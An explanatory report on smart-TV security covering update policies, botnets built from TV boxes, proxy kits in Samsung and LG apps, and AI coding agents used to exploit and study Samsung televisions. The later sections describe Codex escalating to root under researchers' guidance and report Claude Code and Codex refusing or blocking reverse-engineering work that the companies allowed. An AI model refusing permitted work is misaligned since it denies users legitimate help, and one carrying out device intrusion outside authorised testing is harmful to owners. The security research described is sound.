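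LG's *Security update policy for webOS TV* (2022) promises an update at least once a year during the first two years. LG's document for its 2026 sets gives a support period of up to five years. The phrases "up to" and "where possible" let LG decide how much support to provide, so a careful buyer would count on only the minimum.

These minimum periods start at the product's launch, so someone who buys a Samsung television two years later may have only one year of guaranteed security updates left.

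Google publishes security fixes for Android, which Google TV is built on, but Sony, TCL or another brand has to adapt them to its own sets, so the brand's promise of updates matters more than Google's. Roku develops one system for all the brands that use it, which removes some of the duplicated work. Even so, Roku did not fix some flaws until 2025, years after they became public.

Many buyers cannot find out how long a product will be supported. In 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, checked the web pages of 184 connected products. The FTC's *Smart Products Surveyed Fail to Provide Consumers with Information* reports that nearly 89% did not disclose how long the product would get software updates. Only 21 product pages did, according to Consumer Reports' *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices*, and further searching on Google turned up information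 on 60 products. The 89% figure is not specific to televisions, because the sample ranged from smartphones to hearing aids and door locks, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC staff paper finds most smart products manufacturers fail to disclose*. A newer Consumer Reports survey, from October 2026, measured whether companies accept reports of flaws, not how long they fix them. Some governments now require makers to state a support period.

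### The share of sets without support

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how many televisions in use are past their support period. Suppose that makers sell the same number of sets every year, that each set stays in use for U years, and that its support lasts S years from the day of purchase. The sets in use are then those sold in the last U years, and the unsupported ones are those sold more than S years ago. The unsupported share is

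(U − S) / U

With eight years of use and three of support, this gives (8 − 3) / 8, or 62.5%.

Bitdefender estimates that household electronics stay in use for five to ten years and get security support for two to four. The share of sets left unsupported would then range from 20%, with five years of use and four of support, to 80%, with ten years of use and two of support. This range is too wide to give a reliable figure for all televisions, but it shows how much the support period matters. If Samsung supplied security fixes for the seven years of its upgrade promise, and owners kept their sets for eight, the share would be 12.5%.

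When support starts at a TV's launch, people who buy it later get less of that support. If people buy their sets a year after launch on average, three years of support becomes two, and the share of sets in use without support rises from 62.5% to 75%. Growing sales lower the share because more of the sets in use are new. With growth of 5% a year, the original 62.5% falls to about 58%.

The formula estimates only how many sets have no promise of a fix, not how many are vulnerable. An unsupported television may have no serious known flaw, or its owner may never connect it to the internet. A supported set can also be vulnerable until a fix arrives.

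### Bitdefender's data from home routers

The largest recent dataset on flaws in home devices comes from Bitdefender and the router maker Netgear. Their 2026 report covers about 10.4 million home routers from January to September. Le Monde Informatique's *IoT : les vulnérabilités persistent sur les équipements connectés* (2026) gives a total of 6.2 billion observations linking a device to a known vulnerability. Televisions had the largest share of vulnerability observations at 22.7%, just ahead of smart plugs (22.4%) and network storage devices (22%).

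Televisions account for 22.7% of observations, which does not mean that 22.7% of televisions are vulnerable. A type of device's share depends on both how many known flaws each device has and how common the type is. Ten televisions with two flaws each would account for as many observations as one storage device with 20. Stark (2026), in *Your TV could be the most hackable tech in your home*, points out that televisions are much more common than smart plugs and storage devices. Similar shares may therefore mean that the average television has fewer known flaws than the average storage device.

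The system must also count the same flaws repeatedly. In the previous year's edition, Bitdefender (2025) counted 4.6 billion vulnerabilities on 58 million devices, or about 79 per device, but the public catalogue contains only hundreds of thousands of different flaws. It is also unclear what total the 2026 percentages are based on. That total is apparently smaller than 6.2 billion, because the 266.7 million observations that Le Monde Informatique reports for smart plugs are about 4% of 6.2 billion, not 22.4%.

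Comparisons between years are not much help. TechRadar's *A home of interconnected internet-facing devices is a security nightmare, report shows* gives televisions a share of 31% in the 2024 edition, while Bitdefender's 2025 summary gives them 21% and lists streaming devices separately at 26%. Changes in the sample or the categories could explain the drop even if the security of televisions stayed the same.

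Pogorelec (2026), in *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch*, notes that the report's detections include scans and attacks that the routers stopped, and don't show how many households suffered a successful intrusion. Of the 5.4 billion security events the routers recorded, 90.1% were port scans, in which a program automatically checks which services a device or network offers. Most of the rest were 466.6 million attempts to guess passwords. About 455 million of those targeted a remote-access service that mainly serves Windows computers, so they provide little information about televisions.

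Bitdefender sells security products, and Netgear sells routers that include them, so both companies gain if people worry about their televisions. The data also comes from their customers' homes, which may differ from others. The counts are still reasonable evidence that many home devices have known flaws, but they don't measure how likely a television is to be hacked.

Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* that known vulnerabilities with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices. TV owners may not be able to get those patches, because a fix can exist in an open-source project for years before a TV maker offers it to them. Old flaws also become more dangerous if AI makes it quicker to turn a public vulnerability into an exploit.

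### Whether it pays to update old sets

Technical obstacles make updates expensive, but a maker with enough to gain would pay for them. Economic explanations for the lack of updates start from the idea that makers pay for updates while other people get most of the benefit.

One explanation is that buyers cannot see how secure a television is. In a shop, they can compare pictures and prices, but not the age of a kernel or the quality of a maker's testing. A maker that spends more on patches therefore has to charge more for a television that looks no better. The FTC found that the makers of most products did not disclose a support period, and Franken and colleagues found companies that advertised years of free updates while selling products with obsolete browsers. Even after an update, owners may not learn what has changed. LG describes several updates in its release notes only as "Fixing minor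 bugs in software".

Another explanation is that the victims of an attack are often strangers to the TV's maker and its owner. When criminals use a hijacked TV to flood a website with traffic, the website's owner is harmed, but the TV may keep working normally. Neither the maker nor the buyer has much reason to pay to prevent this. Consumer Reports' *Hey Siri, Are You a Zombie?* cites a finding by the internet company Cloudflare that hijacked smart TVs and set-top boxes appeared to be the largest source of such traffic. The finding supports the claim that strangers are harmed, but it is weaker evidence that missing updates are to blame, because criminals infected many cheap TV boxes before sale. A better update policy at Samsung or LG would not have protected those boxes. The explanation is also weaker for spying, where the victim is the maker's own customer.

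A TV maker earns most of its income from a set when it sells it, but the cost of patches continues for years and grows with every model the maker has to test. Fraunhofer ISI's *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors* says that many makers of connected devices prioritize a fast launch and issue updates infrequently. If an old set gets worse, its owner may even buy a new one, though possibly from another brand.

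Advertising income is the best argument that makers have a financial reason to update old smart TVs. The sets show adverts on their home screens and in free channels run by the maker, so they can earn the maker money long after they are sold. The maker loses some of this income when an old television stops working properly or its owner switches to a streaming stick. Samsung's Tizen operating system was running on over 270 million of its televisions at the end of 2023, according to HotHardware's *Samsung Vows To Keep Your Swank TV Relevant For 7 Years*, which is a large audience for its free channels. The same article links Samsung's seven-year promise to competition from TCL and Hisense. Samsung and LG have both committed to years of free upgrades, which would be hard to explain if updating old sets earned them nothing.

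But advertising rewards a maker for keeping the home screen and apps working, and both can work well on an old browser or kernel. Samsung, for example, promises up to seven years of upgrades but guarantees only three years of security updates. In its release notes, LG describes the expansion of its free channels to more countries in more detail than any security fix. Advertising probably helps security indirectly, because a maker that already builds and tests new firmware for an old set can add patches at a lower cost. But the maker can still choose not to add them, and its incentive to update old sets fades as they break or go offline, because fewer people are left to watch the adverts.

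## How hijacked TVs and TV boxes are used

Criminals who hijack a TV or TV box usually want the household's internet connection, which a cheap box provides just as well as an expensive TV. They sell the connection in two main ways. One is for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices flood a target with traffic until it can no longer serve its real users. The other is as a residential proxy, which relays other people's internet traffic so that it appears to come from the home. Customers pay for residential proxies because websites often block traffic from data centres but are reluctant to block ordinary households.

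Slow patching plays a smaller part in this trade than one might expect. Some devices have a weak password or accept commands from anyone who can contact them. Others carry malware that criminals installed before the sale or hid in an unofficial app. In other cases, the owner installed an ordinary app and accepted terms that let a proxy company use the connection. These three routes often overlap.

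### Weak or open access

The Mirai botnet appeared in the summer of 2016 and set the pattern for later ones. It searched the internet for devices such as cameras and video recorders and logged in with factory passwords that their owners had never changed. Mirai hit journalist Brian Krebs's website, Krebs on Security, with 620 gigabits of traffic per second and took it offline for almost four days, according to the site's article *‘Satori’ IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (2019).

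Somebody then leaked Mirai's code, and other criminals built on it. One successor, Satori, used the bandwidth of about 100,000 routers, video recorders, cameras and similar devices. Its makers kept adding ways to exploit flaws in more products, and later versions infected up to 700,000 devices.

Mirai needed devices that it could contact directly from the internet, so it largely passed by televisions and TV boxes behind a home router.

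According to Krebs on Security (2026), the operators of Aisuru, a botnet that emerged in late 2024, used it to start Kimwolf in October 2025. Kimwolf's operators got around home routers by using residential proxies. A proxy relays traffic from inside the home network, so unless the proxy company prevents it, a customer can also send traffic to other devices in the same home. Many cheap TV boxes had no protection against commands sent from inside the network.

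The infected boxes often carried malicious code before Kimwolf arrived. Hackread's *Millions of Android Powered TVs and Streaming Devices Infected by Kimwolf Botnet* reports that the proxy-tracking company Synthient bought several popular models and found such code already running on them. This factory-installed software could give Kimwolf a way into a home network, where the lack of local protection let it infect the box.

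The main early account of Kimwolf is *Kimwolf Exposed*, by XLab, the research laboratory of the Chinese security company QiAnXin. In December 2025, XLab estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices, mainly TV boxes in homes, across 222 countries and regions. About 15% were in Brazil, 13% in India and 10% in the United States.

The Kimwolf botnet normally mostly relayed traffic. CyberInsider reports that over 96% of its commands concerned relaying. Between 19 and 22 November 2025, however, its operators issued 1.7 billion attack commands against internet addresses all over the world. XLab thought that so many commands at so many targets might have had little real effect, and that the operators may have been showing off.

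An attack on 9 December is better evidence of what Kimwolf could do. It reached nearly 30 terabits per second, about 48 times the traffic that Mirai sent to Krebs's website. Both XLab and a large cloud company confirmed that Kimwolf took part.

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Justice Department announced in *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* that investigators had seized domains and virtual servers behind the four botnets, which had together infected more than three million devices. Most of those devices were video recorders, cameras and routers, not TVs or TV boxes.

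The court documents attribute just over 25,000 attack commands to Kimwolf. XLab's figure for three days in November is 68,000 times as large, and neither XLab nor the prosecutors explain the difference. XLab may have counted every address that the operators targeted, while prosecutors may have counted each order once, however many addresses it listed. Because the counts differ so much, the number of "attack commands" is a poor measure of how dangerous a botnet is.

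In May 2026, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. According to Krebs on Security, he faces charges in Canada and one US count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

Seizing a botnet's servers cuts its operators off from the boxes but leaves the boxes as vulnerable as before. On 2 January 2026, Synthient revealed how Kimwolf spreads, and many of the larger proxy companies took steps to block the method, though resellers of their services were slower. Several other botnets have since copied the method and compete for the same devices.

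### Malware before or after the sale

Vo1d is the clearest example of how little investigators may know about an infection. In September 2024, the Russian antivirus company Doctor Web reported that this malware had infected nearly 1.3 million TV boxes in 197 countries, most often in countries such as Brazil, Morocco, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Hacker News describes it as a backdoor, a hidden way in through which the operators could secretly install more software.

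Doctor Web did not know how Vo1d got onto the boxes. It suspected either earlier malware that had gained root access or unofficial firmware with root access built in. The boxes ran outdated versions of Android, so attackers could have exploited publicly known flaws, but nobody has shown that they did.

There is less doubt about BadBox 2.0, whose operators infected devices before sale or through set-up apps. Google counted over 10 million infected devices, several times the counts for Vo1d or Kimwolf, although different organisations produced these counts using different methods.

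A lawsuit like Google's against the BadBox 2.0 operators does not remove the malware from the boxes, and other businesses have used the same pool of hijacked devices. Cybersecurity Help's *Google disrupts one of the world’s largest residential proxy networks IPIDEA* links IPIDEA, a large proxy service, to BadBox 2.0, Aisuru and Kimwolf. Google later found that software components from another service, NetNut, worked as plugins for BadBox 2.0.

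NetNut is the most striking case because its parent, the Israeli firm Alarum Technologies, is listed on Nasdaq. In June 2026 several security firms concluded that NetNut was linked to a botnet called Popa. According to Krebs on Security, Popa had forced millions of TV boxes to relay traffic over the previous four years. Much of this traffic was used for advertising fraud, account takeovers and the mass copying of websites.

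Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) treats NetNut and Popa as one network and estimates that it has at least two million devices. NetNut enrolled them by distributing software kits for smart TVs, streaming boxes and other home devices. In one week in June 2026, Google saw 316 groups of attackers, including criminals and spies, use connections it suspected belonged to NetNut.

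On 2 July the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control devices, and set its Play Protect scanner to disable apps containing NetNut's software and warn users about them. Google says these steps reduced the pool of available devices by millions. The scanner protects people with certified devices, though, and the typical box in the Popa botnet is uncertified.

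Alarum's lawyer promised to cooperate and to help ensure that investigators looked into "any misuse of its infrastructure". This wording suggests that customers abused a legitimate service. The researchers make a more serious charge, that NetNut built the service on devices whose owners had given little or no consent. Krebs on Security reported that Alarum's shares lost about two thirds of their value within a week of the seizure.

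Such a takedown may have a limited effect as long as demand remains. In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, which more than 550 threat groups had used, according to TechRadar. Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, says NetNut then became more popular. IPIDEA stayed in business by reselling other companies' connections. Google expects it will need to act against several connected providers at once to do lasting damage.

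### How researchers count infections

An infected device regularly contacts a server for commands, and it usually finds that server through a domain name. Researchers who gain control of the domain can count the devices that connect. XLab did this with one of Kimwolf's domains in December 2025, checking that each device communicated the way Kimwolf's software does.

This counts internet addresses rather than devices. The count can be too high because many home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, so one box can appear as several. It can also be too low, because two boxes in the same home normally share one address, and boxes that are off or that call a different domain do not appear.

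XLab saw about 1.36 million addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. Many appeared on more than one day, so the three-day total was 2.7 million distinct addresses. XLab based its estimate of 1.8 million on the busiest day, when someone else had shut down other Kimwolf servers and many devices connected to XLab's domain instead. It considered the estimate conservative because it controlled only some of the botnet's domains.

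| Source for Kimwolf | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| QiAnXin XLab, 3–5 December 2025 | 2.7 million | Different addresses over three days |
| QiAnXin XLab, December 2025 | Over 1.8 million | Devices, estimated mainly from the busiest day |
| QiAnXin XLab, after the operators changed servers | About 200,000 | Daily activity still visible to XLab |
| Synthient, January 2026 | Over 2 million | Devices |
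| Synthient, January 2026 | About 12 million | Different addresses in a week |
| US prosecutors, May 2026 | Over a million | Devices worldwide |

The Synthient device count comes from The Hacker News (2026), and the prosecutors' figure comes from Security Affairs' *Authorities arrest 23-year-old accused of running the Kimwolf botnet*. Synthient's two figures work out to about six addresses per device each week, so counting addresses as devices would overstate the botnet's size about sixfold. The device estimates are closer together, between one and two million. The prosecutors' lower number may be the minimum they were confident of stating in court.

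The count fell to 200,000 because XLab could see less of the botnet after the operators moved to new domains, so the fall is also poor evidence of how many boxes had been cleaned.

The botnets overlap, so their device counts can't simply be added together. XLab found that Aisuru and Kimwolf ran on the same devices in the autumn of 2025, and proxy companies resell one another's connections. A single TV box could therefore appear in the totals for BadBox 2.0, Kimwolf and a proxy service.

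### Proxy software in Samsung and LG apps

Branded televisions enter the proxy trade mainly through their official app stores. Sutter (2026), in *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*, describes how the security firm Spur unpacked 6,038 apps for LG's webOS and Samsung's Tizen. Spur searched the files for file names, service names and other signs of the software kits that known proxy companies give to app developers, and found such kits in 2,058 apps.

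Help Net Security's *Residential proxy SDKs are hiding in LG and Samsung smart TV apps* reports that 42.5% of the LG apps and 26.9% of the Samsung apps contained a residential proxy SDK. That works out to about 1,200 of some 2,800 LG apps and nearly 900 of some 3,250 Samsung apps.

The claim that over 40% of webOS apps contained proxy software is therefore well founded, but it only describes the apps available in the store. Spur did not measure how many televisions had the apps installed or how many were relaying traffic. A fish-tank screensaver that hardly anyone installs counts as much towards the 40% as a major streaming service would. Many of the apps seem to exist mainly to carry the proxy. Companies using Bright Data's name published 367 of them, about 18% of the total.

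The method could also miss some apps, since it finds only kits that Spur already knew how to recognise. TechRadar's *Samsung and LG vow to remove 'botnet' apps* calls the kits "botnet code", which goes too far because these apps show a consent screen, while a botnet takes over devices without their owners' permission.

App developers include the kits because the proxy companies pay them. Adverts would spoil an app that just shows a clock, but a proxy earns money without appearing on the screen. A Pac-Man game for Samsung TVs let players accept the proxy instead of watching adverts. The consent screens that Spur examined appeared once, and their terms allowed the proxy to keep running after the user closed the app. The proxy stops only when the user opts out or deletes the app.

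The Norwegian security firm Mnemonic gained root access to its own Samsung television to look more closely at a few apps. One was a Pac-Man game that Samsung had recommended as an Editor's Choice. The game contained a software kit from Bright Data, one of the largest proxy companies, but the kit was dormant, so installing the game did not turn the television into a proxy.

The games' publisher, Play.Works, could activate the kit by changing a setting on its server. It had done so for a football-themed puzzle game, which then asked the user for consent. Play.Works says its games are installed in more than 400 million homes, across several makes of television and set-top box. Each household would have to accept the consent screen before its device could be used as a proxy.

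Mnemonic then watched the traffic passing through a Bright Data proxy in its laboratory. Most of it appeared to come from customers copying data from LinkedIn, online shops and similar sites for commercial datasets. Requests to a university's online book library suggested that someone may have been collecting text to train AI. The traffic was encrypted, so Mnemonic could see only which servers it went to, and one proxy carries a tiny part of the network's traffic. The test therefore gives only limited support to Bright Data's claim that its customers are mostly businesses.

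Bright Data's own numbers need the same caution as the botnet counts. Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your Living Room Is a Node* (2026) reports that the company advertises more than 150 million IP addresses from apps with consent screens. Spur estimated that Bright Data had about 9.5 million active proxies in July 2026. Home IP addresses change, which could account for much of the difference, and Bright Data has an incentive to advertise the larger number because it sells access to these addresses. Spur's estimate also includes devices other than televisions.

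### The dispute over consent

Bright Data told Krebs on Security that every user opts in through a dedicated screen and gets something of value in return. It said it vets every customer and that the accounting firm PwC had audited its practices for a second time. Massive, another proxy company in the study, said it checks whether customers have a legitimate business purpose. Oxylabs said it accepts only approved apps and that outside testers had assessed its controls.

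Spur replied, in effect, that a prompt in a TV app cannot get the informed consent these companies rely on. Few people know what it means to let strangers use their home IP address. The person holding the remote may be a child who wants to get back to the game, while the person who pays the bill never sees the prompt. Massive conceded that owners have no practical way to check what passes through their devices, and said this was partly deliberate, to keep the software simple.

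The proxy companies make a reasonable case for how they choose customers, but a weak one that households understand what they are agreeing to. An audit that confirms a consent screen exists does not show that the viewer knew the proxy would keep running after the game closed.

Proxies pose a security risk even when the owner has consented to them. A proxy can contact the router, cameras and computers in the same home. Proxy companies use filters to stop customers from doing this, but one company's filters failed in the Kimwolf case. Bright Data's kit included a list of local addresses to refuse. Spur did not find a comparable list in the samples it took from Massive and Oxylabs. Oxylabs replied that it filters such traffic both on its servers and in its kit, and that updates can take time to reach apps already on televisions.

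LG promised in July 2026 to suspend any app whose developer did not remove the proxy option. Samsung followed on 3 August. PPC Land reports that Samsung had already restricted new apps with proxy functions, was adding a ban to its developer rules, and was working to find and remove existing apps, but gave no date for finishing. On 21 September, TechRadar still described the removals as something the two companies had committed to do.

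Amazon already prohibited apps that provide proxy services to third parties, and Roku reportedly blocked them too, but such bans are hard to enforce. The Pac-Man app that Samsung's reviewers received was a nearly empty shell that loaded the actual game from the publisher's server, and Mnemonic found the same design across the store. With that design, a developer could submit a clean app, pass the review and add the proxy later, so repeating Spur's scan would be a useful but incomplete test of the promises.

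### What operators earn and households lose

Synthient found that Kimwolf's operators made money by installing apps on the boxes for payment, selling proxy bandwidth and hiring out DDoS attacks. Some users of the four botnets that authorities disrupted in March also demanded money from their victims. Reported losses ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to more than a million for some of Kimwolf's targets.

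Renting out hijacked devices as proxies seems to be a steadier business than DDoS attacks, because large attacks attract the police and the press, and a box that quietly relays web requests can earn money for years. In October 2025 Aisuru's operators overhauled the botnet to rent out devices as proxies, which Krebs on Security called a more low-key, lucrative and sustainable business. Experts told the same outlet that the glut of proxies was supporting large-scale data collection for AI projects, whose programs can use them to pose as home users and get around websites' blocks.

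A household may notice nothing, but its IP address can get a bad reputation. Websites may then treat the family's own visits as suspicious, or its internet provider may block them. If someone uses the connection for fraud or hacking, the activity will first be traced to the home. Other devices are also at risk, because attackers have used NetNut's proxies to spread variants of Mirai inside home networks.

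The published figures on losses cover the targets of attacks, not the owners of the boxes. Cheap infected boxes are hard to remove from the market because buyers who stream films for free and see no damage have little reason to complain.

### Branded sets and new flaws

Most documented hijacking happened on TV boxes. BadBox 2.0 and Vo1d were botnets of TV boxes, and Kimwolf was mainly one. XLab's list of infected models includes vague names such as "SmartTV", so some branded televisions may have been infected too. But none of these counts shows a botnet made up mainly of Samsung, LG or Sony televisions.

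The proxy apps are the exception. Neither Samsung nor LG has published how many households accepted a proxy prompt, so nobody outside the companies can say how large an exception they are. The harm per household was probably smaller than with a hijacked box, because the better-known proxy companies vet their customers and let owners opt out.

| Case | Main devices | Way in | New flaw in the device needed? |
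|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Cameras, video recorders, routers | Factory passwords | No |
| Vo1d | TV boxes | Unknown | Unknown |
| BadBox 2.0 | Uncertified Android devices, many of them TV boxes | Infection before sale or through set-up apps | No |
| Kimwolf | TV boxes | Open local access, reached through proxies | No, but it used a weakness in proxy services |
| NetNut (Popa) | TV boxes and other home devices | Pre-installed software or apps | No |
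| Proxy kits in official apps | Samsung and LG televisions | Terms the user accepted | No |

Kimwolf came closest to depending on a discovery. Its operators had to realise that they could get past the router through proxy services, though they needed no sophisticated exploit to take over the boxes themselves. Once they had found this route, other criminals could copy it.

Criminals have taken control of millions of TV devices with little or no research into new flaws, which matters when judging forecasts of AI-directed botnets or AI-driven worms. An AI agent that finds flaws could make more difference to branded sets than to boxes, because using branded sets as proxies has so far depended on an app store and a viewer willing to press "accept".

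## The 2026 test of an AI agent on a Samsung TV

The most direct evidence on whether an AI agent could break into a branded television comes from one experiment. On 13 April 2026 the security firm Calif reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had turned limited access to a Samsung television into root access. OpenAI was Calif's partner in the project. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes the set-up, the agent's work and the help it needed.

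### What the researchers supplied

Calif's researchers had broken into the television's web browser before Codex started. Codex's task was to get from that foothold to root access.

They also gave Codex source code that matched the television's firmware. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read, and it is much easier to search for mistakes than the machine code on the device. Samsung had released the source code, so an outside attacker could presumably have used it too.

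Codex worked on the television through a second computer. It could send commands to the set, read the results in a log, and write small programs for the television to run. Samsung's software blocks programs that lack an approved signature, but the researchers already had a way around that restriction and gave it to Codex.

In a Hacker News discussion of Calif's report, several readers objected that the researchers had given the agent too much of a head start. One thought that getting the foothold was the hardest part. That may be true of this TV, and a foothold in the browser is valuable because home routers don't block web pages. But attackers do sometimes get this far, so it was reasonable for Calif to test what an agent could do next.

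Readers disagreed about how much the source code mattered. One said that AI models were still unreliable at understanding machine code. Another replied that Codex, with the right tools, could turn machine code back into something readable in about an hour. Both were describing their own experience, and Calif's experiment cannot settle the disagreement because Calif did not repeat it without the source code.

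### What Codex did

The researchers first asked Codex to find a vulnerability, either new or publicly known, that led to root access. They did not supply a flaw or tell it which part of the software to examine. A second instruction required any flaw to exist in the source code, be present on the actual television and be reachable from the browser.

Codex compared the source code with what it could see on the TV and soon had a short list of places to look. In one of them it found what Phan calls "a serious design error". Samsung's software let ordinary programs use a powerful function that they should not have been able to access.

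At that point, Codex's theory was based only on reading code. It wrote a small program to try the flaw on the television in a fairly safe way, then another to confirm that the flaw gave as much power as it had inferred from the code, before building the full exploit. The researchers had not suggested the method it used. When the television blocked access to some information Codex needed, Codex worked it out from another source. On the final run, output from the television showed that the browser's limited access had become root.

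The tests on the device make this result more convincing than a list of suspected flaws would be, because they showed whether the program had root. AI models can write plausible reports about flaws that don't exist or that nobody can exploit, which specialists then have to sort through. Calif also published a technical report that Codex wrote at the end of the session, so other specialists can examine the flaw.

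### The human help

Some accounts made Codex sound more independent than it was. VPNCentral's *Codex reaches root on a Samsung TV* says that the agent had to build a working attack "on its own". It mentions the foothold and the source code, but Calif's researchers also corrected Codex during the work. They already had access to the television and had built the connection that Codex used. Codex did not start from firmware alone or get past a login.

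Phan quotes several of the corrections and says Codex would have gone off track without them. In one case, a researcher noticed that a change Codex planned to make would probably send part of its program out of control. In another, Codex confused the second computer with the television. It also told the researchers to do steps it could have done itself, and one of them had to tell it to get on with the job. At one point the television froze. Later, Codex had trouble repeating something that had already worked.

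These corrections required different amounts of skill. Anyone could have told Codex to run its own commands, and a better harness might make that reminder unnecessary. Spotting the mistake in its program took knowledge of programming. The test therefore suggests that an expert could hand over much of the work to Codex, but it doesn't show that a beginner could have gotten the same result.

The frozen television would also be a bigger problem outside a laboratory. Calif's researchers could restart the set and try again, and Phan jokes about how often the AI rebooted it. An attacker experimenting on someone else's television might lose access at the first crash, and the owner might notice the problem. A sensible attacker would first practise on a set of the same model, which is cheap enough if the model is common.

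### An old set, and no clear reply from Samsung

The television was an older model with an outdated browser and kernel, which made the task easier than it would have been on a new, fully updated set. The test is still relevant because many old sets remain in use, but the result applies more to outdated sets than to the ones now in shops.

An unsigned comment under Calif's post says that the flaw was "resolved in 2020" and that a software update was still available. It reads like a company statement, but nothing connects it to Samsung, and Samsung does not appear to have responded publicly in its own name. In the report, Phan does not mention an earlier fix or say whether Calif had contacted Samsung.

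If the comment is right, Codex found a flaw that Samsung had fixed about six years earlier, on a TV that had never received the fix. This would still be a discovery by the agent, because nobody had told it where the flaw was, but it would not be a zero-day. An owner who had installed the update would have been safe from this particular exploit.

### How far one success goes

Of the five steps that a full attack on people's televisions would involve, the experiment bears on the first two.

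| Step | Evidence from Calif's test |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Codex found one in an old set, with the source code to help |
| Turning it into an exploit | Codex got from a foothold to root, but humans had obtained the foothold |
| Reaching the device | None; the researchers had the television and a working connection to it |
| Repeating this across many models | None; the test used one television |
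| Keeping control | None; the account ends when Codex gets root |

Even for the first two steps, one success shows only that an agent can do this under these conditions. It doesn't show how often. Suppose an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Phan does not say how many attempts Codex made, or whether Calif tried it on other televisions. An agent with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about an 88% chance in twenty. If the reported success was the only attempt, the true success rate is probably not tiny, but it could still be well under half.

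The way Calif chose what to publish adds to the uncertainty. The Samsung test was part of a series in which Calif paired AI models with human experts and published what they found. Such a series tends to favor successes, because an agent that spent a week on another television and found nothing would have left little to write about. Calif sells security services and OpenAI sells Codex, so both companies also had an interest in an impressive result.

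A low success rate would give a TV maker only limited reassurance, because an attacker can try again and needs only one exploit that works on a popular model. The threat depends more on the time and money each attempt takes, including the time of the person correcting the agent. Phan gives neither, so nobody can calculate from this test what an exploit would cost an attacker.

The experiment also had no control group. Calif could have measured what Codex added by giving the same task to equally skilled researchers without an AI agent and comparing how long they took. Calif's own team had already broken into the browser, so they might well have reached root themselves. Calif could also have let Codex work on some TVs without corrections, to measure what the humans added. Without either comparison, it is impossible to tell how much Codex and the humans each contributed.

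Even so, the test is good evidence that an AI agent can cope with a real television, at least an older set with the source code available. Before the test, this was reasonable to doubt, because a television's software is unusual and programs have to run on limited hardware.

### Later attempts

Phan said the "obvious" next step was to let the AI carry out the whole attack, including getting the first foothold. In August 2026, Calif's research index still listed only the one Samsung project. No other team seems to have published a test in which an agent took over a smart TV from start to finish.

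The closest project is by another researcher and is described in hdbreaker's *Pwning Samsung TV Browser*. It targeted a newer Samsung TV, a 2025 model, and covered the part of the attack that Calif's researchers had completed before Codex began. The researcher worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A human chose the direction, formed the hypotheses and made the decisions, while the AI sped up the work.

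Claude Code could not complete the attack by itself. It refused to help with some parts as too risky or unsafe. It also made programming errors that it would not have fixed correctly without guidance, and it kept pursuing ideas that could not work. This is one person's account, and it does not separate the effect of the refusals from that of the errors. The distinction matters because an attacker might use a model that refuses less, but that would not help with such errors.

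In both projects, an AI agent did useful work on a real Samsung television with an expert keeping it on course. The projects don't add up to an end-to-end attack, because they involved different agents, televisions and software, and neither agent completed its part without help.

### An owner's study of Samsung's tracking

Owners can use the same skills to find out what their televisions do. In October 2026 a researcher known as log4j posted claims about tracking on Samsung televisions. Sood (2026) reports in *Researcher raises alarming privacy concerns about Samsung TVs, even those without mics* that log4j had noticed unusually targeted adverts on a 2025 set, gained root access to it and begun to examine its software.

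Chapados (2026) reports in *Researcher claims to uncover 'evil and clever' spyware hidden in smart TVs* that log4j found dozens of pages of functions by running the television's code through an AI agent. The agent seems to have come from OpenAI. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) says in *禁令解封！* (2026) that log4j used the company's service for the analysis. Log4j denied using it to look for vulnerabilities or make exploits.

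Log4j claimed that the television counts sounds such as barking dogs and crying babies and reports the totals to Samsung, and that a set without a microphone looks for one in a connected soundbar or Bluetooth device. Log4j also claimed that the television tracks which YouTube videos people watch and which adverts they skip, and that it may keep sending data about what is on the screen after the owner has turned off this data sharing.

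Samsung advertises the sound detection, which can alert owners to a barking dog or a crying baby. Sharma points out in *No mic?* that the company does not advertise sending the counts to its servers. But according to log4j's own notes, the counters did not prove that an alert had ever appeared, and the full process remained untraced. Sood adds that the published screenshots do not show whether the television sent the information to Samsung. TechRadar's *A Samsung smart TV security report makes some worrying privacy claims* found the details much less sinister than the headlines.

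A television's code shows what it might do, but a function may never run, or may run only when the owner turns on a feature. An AI agent speeds up the search for suspicious functions but doesn't make it easier to tell which ones matter. Codex could check its exploit by seeing whether it had root access, but someone studying tracking has to monitor what the television sends, and encryption may hide the contents.

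The product-testing site RTINGS took this second approach in *Testing Smart TV Tracking*. It reset several televisions, including a Samsung S95F, and monitored their internet traffic with content recognition on and off. Switching the feature off generally stopped the tracking traffic that testers could clearly identify, but on many sets they had trouble separating this traffic from other background communication. The result counts against log4j's claim that the setting doesn't work, but it doesn't rule out tracking the testers couldn't recognise.

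OpenAI suspended log4j's account for "cyber abuse" on 23 October, two days after the first posts about the television. It restored the account on 3 November and apologised for suspending it by mistake. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that other Codex users had also received warnings or lost their accounts, and that Claude Code had refused some requests to turn programs back into readable code. An OpenAI engineer called the Codex blocks "mostly accidental" and said the company allowed reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how it functions).

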